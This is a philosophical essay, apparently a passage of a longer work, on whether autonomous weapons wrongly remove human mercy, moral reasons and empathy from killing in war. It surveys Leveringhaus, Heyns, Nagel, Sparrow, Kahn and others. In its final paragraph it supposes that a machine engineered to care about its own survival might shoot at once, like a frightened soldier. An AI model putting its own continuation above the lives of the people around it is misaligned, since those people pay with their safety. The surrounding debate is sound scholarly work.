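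This separates two objections to autonomous weapons that are easy to confuse. The first is that a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender breaks the law, which better sensors might fix. The second is that even a weapon that recognised every surrender could still lawfully shoot the man enjoying the sun.

The ICRC tried to narrow this gap in guidance published in 2009. It argued that the principles of humanity and military necessity create a duty to use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. This duty would often require soldiers to capture an enemy they could easily take alive. Important states and commentators largely rejected it, according to *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), so whether to spare such an enemy remains mostly the soldier's choice.

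### What the weapons would remove

Leveringhaus, Heyns, and Shany and Shereshevsky each argue that autonomous weapons would remove something valuable from encounters like the one at Anzio. Leveringhaus locates the loss in the attacker, Heyns in the man he attacks, and Shany and Shereshevsky in the structure of the law.

Leveringhaus's *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) focuses on the attacker, restating a case from his earlier work as the "Argument from Human Agency". An autonomous weapon has agency of a sort, because it acts on its surroundings and changes them. Its users may be unable to predict which of several enemy soldiers it will attack, but once it has selected one, it carries out its programming. A soldier who has chosen a target can still lower his rifle out of pity. Leveringhaus argues that removing people from the point of firing therefore makes it impossible to revise a decision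 to kill.

Leveringhaus's claim is too strong as stated. The defensible version is that human beings can respond to reasons that nobody foresaw. Engineers can give a weapon conditions for breaking off an attack, such as a child coming into view, and a weapon that breaks off has in some sense revised the decision. But it cannot easily break off for a reason that nobody wrote down or trained into it, and no list of abort conditions would have included a soldier holding up his trousers.

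Heyns also observed that soldiers sometimes hold back from a killing that is lawful but awful. If autonomous weapons use all the force the law allows, they will kill people whom a soldier would have spared. In his more distinctive argument, which Heller quotes, Heyns says the most offensive part of being killed by a machine is "the deprivation of hope for some kind of mercy or reprieve". He thought that because nobody is deliberating, the victim cannot make a higher appeal or hope for human empathy.

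This argument is more persuasive when the two sides are face to face. A wounded man who watches a soldier walk towards him can plead, show a photograph of his family or simply look frightened, and this occasionally works. The argument is less persuasive when the target never knows that he is under attack. A machine that killed the German at Anzio instantly would not have deprived him of any hope of reprieve, because he had no idea that he needed one.

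Shany and Shereshevsky, both professors of law, point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not require them to. In a shorter account of their argument, they describe the law as a ceiling on the harm an army may do, and the harm it actually does as a floor. For example, an army that could lawfully kill a thousand enemy soldiers in a month might kill six hundred. It might spare the other four hundred out of compassion, because politicians want a reconciliation after the war, or for no clear reason. If the army then programs its weapons to attack every lawful target they find, it requires attacks that the law only permits, and the floor rises to the ceiling. Shany and Shereshevsky think this would undermine the law's purpose of humanising war, even if the weapons never broke a rule.

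They also argue that a dignified life includes a sense that other people have not fixed one's fate in advance. As long as a human must decide whether to fire, both sides can believe that events might turn out differently.

The image of floor and ceiling is helpful, but it makes human armies look better than they are, because some soldiers exceed what the law allows by killing prisoners and civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky set this aside by assuming a weapon that obeys the law at least as well as people do. A commander also need not order his weapons to attack everything the law allows. He can confine them to one valley or to tanks, or leave them in the depot, and each of those choices keeps the floor below the ceiling. Their argument is therefore a prediction about how armies would use such weapons, rather than a necessary truth about machines. The prediction seems reasonable, since an army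 that buys a weapon for its speed has little reason to restrict it.

Engineers could build a weapon that declines one lawful attack in ten at random. The outcome of each attack would be uncertain, fewer people would die than the law allows, and a victim who knew the odds would have grounds for hope. Yet it would be odd to say that such a weapon preserved anyone's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky's second argument must therefore depend on choice rather than uncertainty, though they count even a whim as a choice worth preserving. A whim to spare someone is closer to the random weapon than to what happened at Anzio. Leveringhaus's appeal to pity better explains why anyone should care about preserving that choice.

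Shany and Shereshevsky also require very little of the human choice. Many armies now use software that recommends targets to a human operator, and critics fear that operators approve the recommendations almost automatically. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that even a constrained choice may satisfy their concern about dignity, because the operator can still decline. If so, an officer who approves a hundred strikes in an afternoon without reading the files preserves what they value. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons because of what happened at Anzio will probably want more than an operator who is able to decline.

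### Heller's objections

Heller accepts that soldiers sometimes spare their enemies but denies that this counts for much against autonomous weapons. His first argument is that the law does not require such mercy. Leveringhaus agrees that it doesn't but considers this irrelevant, since "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". It can be better not to carry out a permissible killing, especially in war, where many people die only because they wore a uniform and stood in the wrong place.

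Eggert (2022) replies more boldly in *Handle With Care* that the law permits many morally wrong killings for reasons that apply only to human beings. The law lets a conscript on the unjust side of a war kill defenders who have done nothing to lose their right to life, partly because he may be acting under duress or have been deceived about the war, and because it would be unfair to forbid a blameless person from defending himself. A robot suffers no duress and has no life to defend, so she thinks the permission should not automatically extend to it.

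If Eggert is right, a machine that shot the German at Anzio might wrong him even though the law would have permitted a soldier to shoot him. But her argument also makes sparing him a matter of justice rather than mercy, because a man with a moral right not to be killed is owed his life, as in the first half of Murphy's puzzle. Eggert considers the objection that weapons are only tools, which people may use under the same uncertainty and with the same mistaken beliefs as before. She answers that a justification for lenient rules about human conduct does not automatically cover automated killing. That is true, but a weapon guarding a trench also protects frightened conscripts, and their fear is part of what justified the permission.

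Heller next objects that this kind of mercy belongs to an older sort of war. He adds two examples to that of the high-altitude bombardier: a soldier who fires a rocket at a target fifty miles away, and a drone operator whose targets look like smudges moving on a screen. A bomber's crew can still refuse, but Leveringhaus concedes that operators may have almost no chance to override some supervised weapons. He concludes that many weapons already in use are more troubling than people assume. This is consistent with his argument, but it makes the argument less useful to a campaign that wants to single out autonomous weapons. Heller may overstate how little operators see, since soldiers have surrendered to drones that were filming them.

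In a footnote, Heller cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who makes the same point. Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle show mercy, if the victims' hope that he will is as futile as it would be with a machine. The answer must be no, and this is a serious problem for Heyns, because a hope that nobody could reasonably hold does little for a person's dignity. However, Birnbacher's example comes from the kind of killing in which people are least likely to relent. It shows that having a person in the cockpit is not enough, but a person with a rifle, thirty yards from a man who is begging, may still offer him some hope of mercy.

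Duncan MacIntosh, another philosopher whom Heller quotes, thinks the victim may even be better off facing a machine. The victim of a human killer may feel anguish as well as terror, because the killer could take pity on him but will not. A machine would spare him that anguish. MacIntosh is probably right about some victims. But the anguish and the hope of being spared both depend on the killer being able to stop, and few people in that position would give up the hope to avoid the anguish.

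Heller also thinks mercy is too rare to matter. He claims that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to, although the Vietnam figure behind this counts soldiers who shot at the enemy, which is a different thing. Even if he is right, the remaining 10% would be many soldiers in a large war, so the rarity of mercy weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

The strongest practical objection to mercy is that an enemy who is spared may later kill. Heller says that the German at Anzio was trained to kill and would do so if he lived, and that for all the British knew, he might later have executed Allied prisoners or murdered Jews. Leveringhaus concedes that pity may be inappropriate towards some enemies, such as a militia on its way to commit a massacre.

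However, the German might equally have deserted, fallen ill or spent the rest of the war on kitchen duty. In most wars most soldiers survive, so the average soldier kills less than one enemy soldier. Someone who counted every soldier's life equally, and knew nothing else about the German, would therefore expect to save more lives by sparing him than by shooting him. Heller's conclusion requires giving more weight to the lives of one's own side, or to the justice of its cause. Both are defensible, and the second is a very strong reason in a war against Nazi Germany. The sergeant also had a stronger argument than the average implies, because this German now knew where the trench was.

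The law sometimes requires soldiers to accept the risk that worries Heller. They may not kill a wounded enemy who is currently unable to fight, even if his own side is likely to rescue him and send him back into combat. The man at Anzio, however, could have picked up a rifle within minutes.

Leveringhaus thinks that occasional mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller's last objection is that this holds only while mercy stays occasional. If enough soldiers declined to shoot, their side would lose, which would be welcome if they were the aggressors but a disaster if they were defending their country. The two disagree less than they appear to, because Leveringhaus does not want mercy to become a policy. A country can likewise value conscientious objectors without wanting every conscript to become one. Heller's point about aggressors also gives some support to his opponents,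 since autonomous weapons would remove reluctance from both sides, including the side that ought to lose.

A defender of autonomous weapons can still argue that if they killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, this might outweigh the loss of the mercy that soldiers occasionally show. Leveringhaus accepts this. He takes objections based on dignity to rule out such trade-offs, but says that his own argument only raises the standard the weapons must meet. Shany and Shereshevsky make the same concession. None of these writers says how many lives the weapons would have to save to meet that standard.

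### Anzio with a soldier and with a weapon

Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their case would weaken if engineers built weapons that held fire where the law allowed them to shoot, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. For example, a weapon monitoring the same stretch of ground at Anzio in 1944 could have one extra rule that forbids it to fire at an enemy soldier who is resting and unarmed.

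In the original case, the soldiers see the German, recognise his mood and argue about him. They decide to frighten him off rather than kill or ignore him. Afterwards they have to face the sergeant, who may be right. They might have decided differently if the German had been on a path to a wounded comrade of theirs.

The weapon detects a man, finds no rifle, classifies his movements as rest and holds fire. The German goes back to his own lines, perhaps unaware that anything happened. In one respect he is safer than he would be with soldiers, who might have been tired or newly bereaved, or had the sergeant on watch. The rule also protects men who would arouse nobody's sympathy. If the enemy learned of it, any soldier could protect himself from that weapon by putting down his rifle and lying in the grass. This protection would be more dependable than the hope Heyns described, though some soldiers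 would surely exploit it to rest between attacks.

So the rule reproduces the result, perhaps more often and more fairly than the soldiers would. It may even reproduce some of the concern, because a government that adopted it, knowing that some of its own soldiers would die as a result, would be giving up an advantage for the sake of people it had permission to kill. That resembles an amnesty, which people commonly call merciful even though the ruler who grants it has never met the prisoners. The rule would also address much of the worry about floor and ceiling, since the weapon would kill fewer people than the law allows.

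But nobody would have looked at this German and decided that he should live. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the weapon's restraint would be scripted, just as its fire would be, and they are unsure how far such restraint would meet their concern about choice. The lack of a human decision makes no difference to an argument about outcomes, because the man is alive, but it may be decisive for an in-principle argument. Anyone defending the in-principle argument still has to explain why a man who gets home safely should care how the decision was made.

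The rule also covers only the situations its drafters foresaw. It covers rest, so it would probably protect the man in the bath and perhaps the man with the cigarette. It would not protect Orwell's messenger, who was running, on duty and in plain view. A programmer who heard the story could add an exception for soldiers holding up their trousers as they run, but the weapon would still shoot a soldier running with one boot missing.

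## Whether killing requires a person who acts for moral reasons

Several philosophers who object to autonomous weapons in principle hold that a killer must stand in a certain relation to his victim, or must kill for the right kind of reason. Neither condition requires pity, so a soldier who felt nothing for the German at Anzio could meet either one. These arguments are therefore not weakened by the fact that soldiers rarely show mercy. They are harder to defend because armies already kill many people with shells and mines, and it is not obvious why an autonomous weapon should be worse.

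### Nagel on hostility between persons

The idea of a relation between killer and killed comes from Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay prompted by the conduct of the Vietnam War. Nagel contrasts utilitarianism, which is concerned with what will happen, with absolutism, which is concerned with what one is doing. His absolutist may kill on a large scale in a just cause, but there are limits that no benefit can justify crossing. Nagel grants that in an extreme case a person may have no choice but to cross them, though he thinks this does not make it all right.

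The limits follow from Nagel's view that hostility is a relation between persons, so hostile treatment must respond to something about the person who receives it. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he may not mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because the quarrel is about the fare.

In the same way, a soldier may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at his position. Nagel thinks this treats the man as a human being because it is aimed at the threat he presents. Suppose the soldier could instead distract and capture the man by shooting his wife and children, who are standing nearby. The man might survive, but the soldier would have used the man's family as a means, which Nagel calls Hiroshima on a smaller scale. The principle also protects combatants from some weapons. Flamethrowers and dum-dum bullets do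 far more than stop a soldier, so they attack the man as well.

Nagel admits that the idea is difficult to state. Roughly, whatever we do intentionally to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise in the act an attitude towards him. Nagel says that an attack that responds to nothing about its victim becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". One test is whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could tell his enemy that only one of them can survive, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to burn them to give their government an incentive to surrender.

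None of this requires the soldier to feel anything for his enemy. Nagel says that whether we may kill someone depends on what he is doing. In his view, we may kill a conscript who drives a tank towards us, even if he has nothing but love in his heart, but not a hairdresser who supports his government's evil policies.

### Sparrow and the missing relation

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could justly be held responsible for deaths caused by a highly sophisticated autonomous weapon. In 2016 he added an argument from Nagel, which Skerker, Purves and Jenkins summarise in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. According to this argument, to wage war justly, an attacker must establish a relation with the people he attacks and acknowledge the facts about them that make them legitimate targets. Sparrow argues that when a weapon selects the target,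 in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, which he considers profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow also considers the reply that, if the weapon is only a tool, the relation holds between its victims and the officer who launched it. A missile officer who fires at coordinates a thousand kilometres away does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If people who use missiles and mines can respect their victims, it is hard to see why the user of an autonomous weapon cannot. But Sparrow notes that people are uneasy about mines too, so the comparison does not entirely favour the weapon.

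Sparrow therefore turns to what an attack expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow thinks killing by machine is similar because most people already see it as contemptuous, so an army that does it treats its enemies with contempt.

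Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced by Sparrow's objection, because other weapons that people condemn as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and autonomous weapons need not. Sparrow's example of the corpse seems a fair answer, since it is a wrong that causes the victim no suffering. His reliance on custom is a bigger problem. Cremation once scandalised many Christians but now offends few. If people got used to machines that kill, Sparrow's objection would lose its force, even though nothing about the killing would have changed. Someone who thinks the machine wrongs its victim will want a reason that does not depend on custom.

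Skerker and colleagues also dispute Sparrow's use of Nagel. They read Nagel as concerned with the target of the violence, whom an attacker respects by attacking him for something he chose to do. A sophisticated weapon could meet that condition if it fired only at armed personnel. This reading fits the machine gun example well, but it fits less well with Nagel's demand that an attack show an attitude to the victim, since only a person can have an attitude. Yet tank crews can recognise why someone is shelling them even though the battery never sees them. The same could be true of advancing men attacked by an autonomous weapon.

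Nagel's principle therefore seems to permit some autonomous weapons and forbid others, depending on the target profile. It would permit a weapon that fired at people who were firing, but not one that fired at any man of military age in a certain district, because Nagel says the threat from an army does not consist merely in the fact that its members are men. The principle would equally forbid firing at those men if a person pulled the trigger.

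### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules that a machine could follow. The second is that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war has to act for the right reasons, and a machine acts for no reasons at all. This second objection would apply even if the machine's decisions were always as good as a person's.

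The requirement has a precedent in just war theory, which addresses when and how states may fight. It requires a government to have a just cause and to go to war because of that cause, rather than use it as a pretext. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to each soldier's conduct in battle. They borrow an example to show that reasons can change what an act is. If a man gives Mary flowers to cheer her up, he acts generously, but if he does it to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully.

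Skerker and colleagues explain that, on the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. The argument assumes that an autonomous weapon has no such states, though whether a machine could ever have them is a separate question.

Purves and colleagues use two imaginary soldiers to support the requirement that whoever kills must act for moral reasons. The first is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring state populated mainly by that group invades his country, he enlists and kills scores of its soldiers, always within the rules. The second is a sociopath who likes following orders and also keeps to the rules. In a passage quoted by Dombrovszki (2021) in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he takes no pleasure in harming people, but he never treats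 the harm an act would do as a reason against it. Purves and colleagues expect us to be troubled by both men, and they think that using an autonomous weapon is like deploying the sociopath. They accept that some sociopaths will get past the recruiters, but they distinguish tolerating a few from adopting a policy of sending many to war.

The example of the racist soldier supports the argument less than it seems to, because it shows at most that a soldier should not kill for bad reasons, and a machine has no bad reasons. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the earlier paper, acknowledge that if most soldiers killed out of hatred, a rule against bad motives would favour replacing them with machines.

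So the argument depends on the sociopath, who lacks good reasons without having bad ones. The example assumes that he always obeys the rules, but this is hard to believe of a man who sees nothing wrong with hurting people, and our unease may partly be a reasonable fear of what he will do if his orders change. That fear belongs to the outcome argument. If we were certain that he would never break a rule, we might still think badly of him. But it is less clear that an enemy he lawfully shot would have a complaint that the enemy would not have if a kinder soldier had shot him in the same circumstances.

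Ordinary soldiers also kill because they are frightened, because a sergeant told them to, or because they want to keep a friend alive. Some of these may count as right reasons, but a strict requirement to act for the right reasons would make much lawful killing by decent people wrong. Purves and colleagues allow that the requirement could be outweighed if autonomous weapons behaved much better than human soldiers.

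### Mines and driverless cars

Purves and colleagues concede that their view has an awkward consequence for mines. A mine that explodes under soldiers but not civilians is open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They still regard its ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement.

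However, a soldier who steps on the discriminating mine seems to have no more to complain about than if he had stepped on an ordinary one. In both cases, someone who wanted to kill soldiers laid the mine, and the mine itself has no reasons. The only difference is that the discriminating mine would not have exploded under a child. If that difference does not wrong the soldier, the device's lack of reasons probably does not wrong him either.

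Driverless cars present the opposite problem, because most people welcome them. A car may have to swerve towards either a cyclist or a group of pedestrians and, like an autonomous weapon, it does not act for reasons. Purves and colleagues point out that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars will face such choices only rarely. They add that they would not be greatly concerned if their argument ruled out driverless cars too.

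Dombrovszki thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a double standard, and he rejects both distinctions. He argues that an army can also deploy weapons for a good purpose, such as protecting civilians in a just war. He also argues that because combatants are legitimate targets, a comparison of how often the machines make lethal decisions should include only accidental killings of non-combatants. He says the difference is then slight. But this second argument assumes what is in dispute, because Purves and colleagues think even killing a legitimate target requires the right reasons.

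A better distinction is whether the machine has to harm someone to do its job. A car that swerves would have done its job perfectly if everybody had survived, but a weapon that attacks a person succeeds by killing or disabling him. Nagel similarly separates what we do to people from what merely happens to them as a result of what we do. In his example, a doctor who has only enough medicine for one of two patients does not kill the one she leaves untreated.

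The comparison with cars therefore doesn't undermine an argument about intentional killing. But Purves and colleagues state their requirement for decisions about life and death, which would also cover hospital software that allocated the last ventilator. They would have to narrow the requirement and explain why reasons matter so much more when a death is intended.

### What combatants owe one another

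Skerker and colleagues try to ground the objection in an agreement between soldiers. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same moral permission to attack each other within the rules, whichever side is in the right. Many philosophers reject this doctrine, and it conflicts with Eggert's argument that the law permits some morally wrong killings. Skerker and colleagues do not defend it at length. They want to explain why killing by machine repels people, and they suspect that soldiers, and perhaps the public, think about war this way.

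On this account, we can treat a volunteer soldier as having given up only his right not to be attacked by enemy combatants who fight by the rules. If he had given up his right not to be attacked by anyone, any passer-by would be allowed to shoot him. In return, he gains permission to attack the enemy.

Only someone capable of having duties can hold such a permission, because its holder must be able to judge when not to use it. For example, a landlady entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent may decide to wait because he is seriously ill. Nobody waives their rights in favour of a tool such as a toaster or a drill, so a soldier cannot have given an autonomous weapon permission to target him. Nor can the enemy officer transfer his own permission to the weapon, just as an accountant who may read a client's financial documents may not send them to another firm. An officer who deploys the weapon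 breaks the agreement, and a soldier who survives its attack can rationally resent him.

This explains why a long-range missile might be acceptable when an autonomous weapon is not. The missile officer never sees his victims, but he makes the targeting decision himself and has permission to make it.

The accountant example is of limited help because it leaves open whether an autonomous weapon is more like another firm or like tax software. A client who would object to another firm might not mind if her accountant ran the figures through tax software, although nobody thinks she has waived any rights in the software's favour. The terms of the agreement are also open to question. Skerker and colleagues justify the existing terms partly by their benefits to both armies, which can pursue their aims without inflicting needless suffering. If autonomous weapons recognised surrender more reliably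 than frightened infantrymen do, soldiers on both sides might prefer terms that allowed them.

According to another objection, a simple weapon is merely the means by which an officer kills, while one sophisticated enough to obey the laws of war must understand morality, so soldiers could give up their rights to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. They reply that a sophisticated weapon might identify objects more accurately and react faster than soldiers, and so obey the law as well as they do without understanding why killing matters.

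The reply seems right, but it leaves the objection with a strange implication. As with the mine, improving the weapon creates the wrong. A munition that homed in on anything with the heat signature of a tank would probably count as a simple tool, and its use would break no agreement, but a far more discriminating weapon would wrong everyone it killed.

### The weapon as an instrument

Heller holds that the people who set a weapon's targeting rules have made the decision to kill, which challenges all three arguments. If he is right, the relation that Sparrow says is missing exists between the commander and the victim, the commander can act for the right reasons, and no permission has passed to a machine. Dombrovszki similarly suggests that it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention.

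Skerker and colleagues answer the philosopher Michael Robillard, who holds that a weapon only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it. They say that soldiers have a moral relationship with those who decide to use a weapon, but not with its designers. Otherwise an army could target a retired engineer for an aircraft he had worked on thirty years earlier. This argument excludes the designers but not the commander, who decides to use the weapon. They say that the commander does not count as the one who targets the weapon's victims, because the weapon has partial agency. That is hard to accept, because a man who sets a vicious dog loose in a crowd has attacked whoever it bites.

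Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who replied to Heller in 2025, criticize the idea that such a weapon is a neutral instrument. They argue that systems which process human beings as data encourage their users to see human beings that way too. This suggests that the person who decides may do so badly, because the system has already classified who looks like a target, but it does not show that nobody decides. Evidence about operators could show how far this happens.

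The worry is greatest when engineers train a weapon on examples instead of writing its rules. A commander may intend to attack enemy fighters, while the weapon attacks whatever it has learned to classify as a fighter. If it kills a farmer carrying a spade, the commander is responsible for using it, but he never judged that the farmer, or anyone like him, should die. Heller's account explains who is answerable for the farmer's death better than it explains whose reason he was killed for.

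Heller's example of barrage fire raises a problem for this criticism. Critics who insist on a reason for each death have to condemn barrages as well. If they instead accept a general reason, such as stopping an advance, they have to accept that the user of an autonomous weapon can have the same reason.

### Kahn on dignity

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, raises a different challenge to the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity. Kahn takes dignity to be a high moral status, based at least partly on people's capacity to govern their own lives. He thinks an act in a just war shows basic respect for it if the act is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A weapon meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would.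 Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can do so, and says that using today's fairly primitive ones could violate dignity.

He then imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a strategic point. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but an advanced autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapon. If capturing the point would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians, he thinks dignity requires it. In the last version, the officer also has well-disciplined soldiers, but the weapon is still more accurate. Kahn again concludes that the officer should use the weapon, unless there is some other reason not to.

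These cases are a strong argument against a total ban based on dignity, because civilians have dignity as well. They show less about the enemy soldiers holding the point, whom Sparrow has in mind. Kahn's standard concerns only what an attacker does, so a machine that behaves like a good soldier meets it, but his opponents deny that behaviour is enough.

Kahn describes a university that has to clear vermin from a derelict building and could send either workers or a robot. Few people would object to sending the robot, but many are appalled at the thought of sending one to kill human beings, because it seems to treat them as vermin. Kahn argues that even if this objection is correct, it does not support a ban without exceptions.

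A strict absolutist might disagree. Nagel's absolutist must never commit murder but need not do everything possible to prevent it, and someone could say the same about disrespect. The officer would then have to let others assault the civilians rather than treat enemy soldiers disrespectfully himself. But Nagel reserves his absolute prohibition for the worst acts, such as torture and murdering the harmless, and an absolutist would need a further argument to show that killing an armed enemy with the wrong kind of weapon is one of them. Purves and colleagues, like Leveringhaus, would allow the officer's reasons to outweigh the objection if the difference in lives was large enough.

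### Which of the arguments need empathy

Nagel's argument does not require empathy. A soldier could hate the man throwing grenades and still satisfy the principle if he fired because of the grenades. The soldier has to recognise the man as a person, which may take some cognitive empathy, but he need not share the man's fear or wish him well. Sparrow's argument from custom does not require empathy either, since a gesture can be contemptuous whatever the person making it feels.

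The argument from right reasons requires the killer to be moved by moral considerations. Compassion can move someone this way, but a soldier with a cold temperament might also spare a prisoner simply because he believed that killing him was wrong. The argument therefore does not depend on empathy, but it would fail if a machine could treat moral considerations as reasons.

Skerker and colleagues rely most heavily on feeling. They say that anyone to whom soldiers could give up their rights must appreciate the value of life. In their view, this involves valuing his own life, knowing that he will die, and having a "felt recognition" that other people's lives matter as much to them as his does to him. They deny that a machine could have this appreciation, partly because they doubt that it could feel anything. They exclude soldiers' dogs and some psychopaths on the same grounds.

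Yet they defend the missile officer by saying that he can still grapple intellectually with the seriousness of what he does. If that is enough, they could drop the requirement of feeling, and the question would be whether a machine with no life to lose can understand what a life is worth. Otherwise, an officer who has never felt the value of an enemy's life is no more entitled to launch the missile than the machine would be.

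## Whether a machine could have empathy at all

Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could feel that people's lives matter, and most critics of autonomous weapons assume that none could. Some of their reasons count only against felt empathy, meaning affective empathy or compassion that the machine really feels, while others also count against functional empathy. Some apply to every possible machine and some only to those built now. Much of the literature concerns chatbots and care robots, whose users want comfort, so its conclusions do not always apply to weapons.

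### Consciousness

Sharing a man's fear means feeling something, and only a conscious being can feel. So if machines are not conscious, they have no felt empathy. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, traces AI's lack of guilt and compassion to its lack of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She does not expect this to change soon, because people in the field want systems that achieve goals well, and they have little interest in making them conscious.

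This argument does not affect functional empathy. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, imagines a weapon that would risk its own destruction to preserve human life. It might protect people better than a tired soldier would, but it could not feel the weight of a decision to kill. Haiden thinks this lack of feeling is the real concern of critics who say that killing by machine violates human dignity. He doubts that it proves them right, since a machine need not appreciate life to protect it.

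The premise that no machine can be conscious is open to dispute. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature pull away, cry out and avoid the same thing next time. On this view, a machine with the right organisation would have feelings, whatever it was made of.

In the 1990s the philosopher David Chalmers supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals, so he goes on talking and behaving as before. If chips cannot support feeling, his feelings must fade or vanish while he sincerely insists that he feels fine. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that a system organised like a conscious brain would be conscious too.

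A sceptic can reply that perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that computation alone is probably not enough and that consciousness may depend on being alive. Sceptics also point out that simulating a storm on a computer does not make anything wet. But a computer that simulates addition really does add. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether pity is more like a storm or more like addition, and nobody has settled the question.

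Functionalism, however, gives little reason to think existing weapons have empathy. On this view, a machine needs the right internal organisation as well as the right output, and a sentry gun with a rule against firing at children has nothing inside it that plays the role pity plays in a person. A functionalist can therefore agree that today's weapons feel nothing and still deny that this must be true of every machine.

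### Attention and the motive to help

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, reach a stronger conclusion about medicine, calling empathic AI there "impossible, immoral, or both". They argue that someone giving empathy must attend to the patient, follow the shifts in his feelings and want to help him, but needs no particular conscious sensation. In their view, a machine has no wish to help, so even one whose responses matched a good nurse's would help only by accident. In a footnote they extend this to future machines that might be conscious, which they say would also lack the motive. Other writers cite them for a different view, that machines lack experience.

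"Accident" seems the wrong word. A smoke alarm does not want to save anyone, but it is no accident that it sounds when the house is on fire. Montemayor and colleagues also assume a lot in the footnote. If a machine had the same organisation as the nurse, including whatever keeps her watching a patient who says he is fine, they would have to explain why that did not amount to a motive.

Their evidence is about what patients notice. Patients tell doctors more when they sense that the doctor is responding to their feelings. They are more likely to follow treatment if the doctor seems concerned about worrying news, and cancer patients cope better after a diagnosis if they felt that the doctor was with them. A soldier half a mile from a weapon gains none of these benefits, and needs the weapon not to fire. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the capacities an empathic AI needs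 depend on what people use it for, and that some kinds of therapy require the patient to feel truly cared for. The closest case in war is a wounded man pleading with the soldier standing over him, and even he would probably accept being spared without feeling cared for.

A health researcher might not require a machine to have feelings to count as empathetic. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. That definition covers cognitive empathy and some functional empathy. It would not reassure anyone who worries about torturers, since a torturer can also understand his prisoner's feelings and tell him so.

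### A body that can be hurt

Amanda Sharkey argues that robots cannot empathise with pain because they have no living bodies. A similar argument appeals to mortality. The political scientist Valerie Morkevicius, quoted by Wilson (2025) in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, writes that awareness of how fragile life is makes us treat killing as "a morally serious activity, not only for the other, but for ourselves". A weapon has nothing comparable to lose if an army can copy its software onto another machine. *Why care resists coding* also describes care as an embodied practice grounded in mutual vulnerability, but it attributes the limits of medical AI to how engineers currently build and deploy it.

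A person need not have felt a particular kind of hurt to recognise it in others, or apparently to feel for them. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied patients who had been unable to feel pain since birth. These patients tended to underestimate other people's pain when they saw an injury without any sign of emotion, but they judged pain from faces about as well as anyone else. Empathy also doesn't seem to require knowledge of death. A two-year-old may try to comfort a crying friend long before she understands that people die, though she may need that knowledge to grasp what killing is.

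The patients had experienced fear, grief and disappointment, and their bodies could be harmed. The study therefore does not show that something with no stake in anything could feel for others. If empathy requires a stake, engineers might try to give machines one.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) proposes robots that would have to look after themselves much as living things do. Living things must keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within limits or die, and in animals like us feelings register how well this is going. The robots would be made of soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, and damage would be bad for the robot itself. Man and Damasio's two rules for a well-behaved machine of this kind are to feel good and to feel empathy.

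Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed the proposal in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They complain that work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising and displaying emotion and neglects affect, an approach they think encourages sociopathic behaviour. They want machines to be vulnerable themselves, so that they have a basis for responding to harm done to others.

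Building such a machine would answer much of the argument from the body, but it would not settle the argument from consciousness, because a robot could regulate its temperature and avoid damage without feeling anything. A functionalist might accept that an elaborate enough version had feelings. Seth would probably ask how closely the machine resembled a living thing. Even if it felt nothing, it might behave more considerately than a machine that only recognised emotions, so the proposal could contribute to functional empathy.

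Engineers who tried to make a weapon merciful by making it vulnerable might make it frightened instead, which could be disastrous. A machine that cared about its own survival would have the same reason as a frightened soldier to shoot at once, and its empathy would have to be strong enough to overcome that reason.

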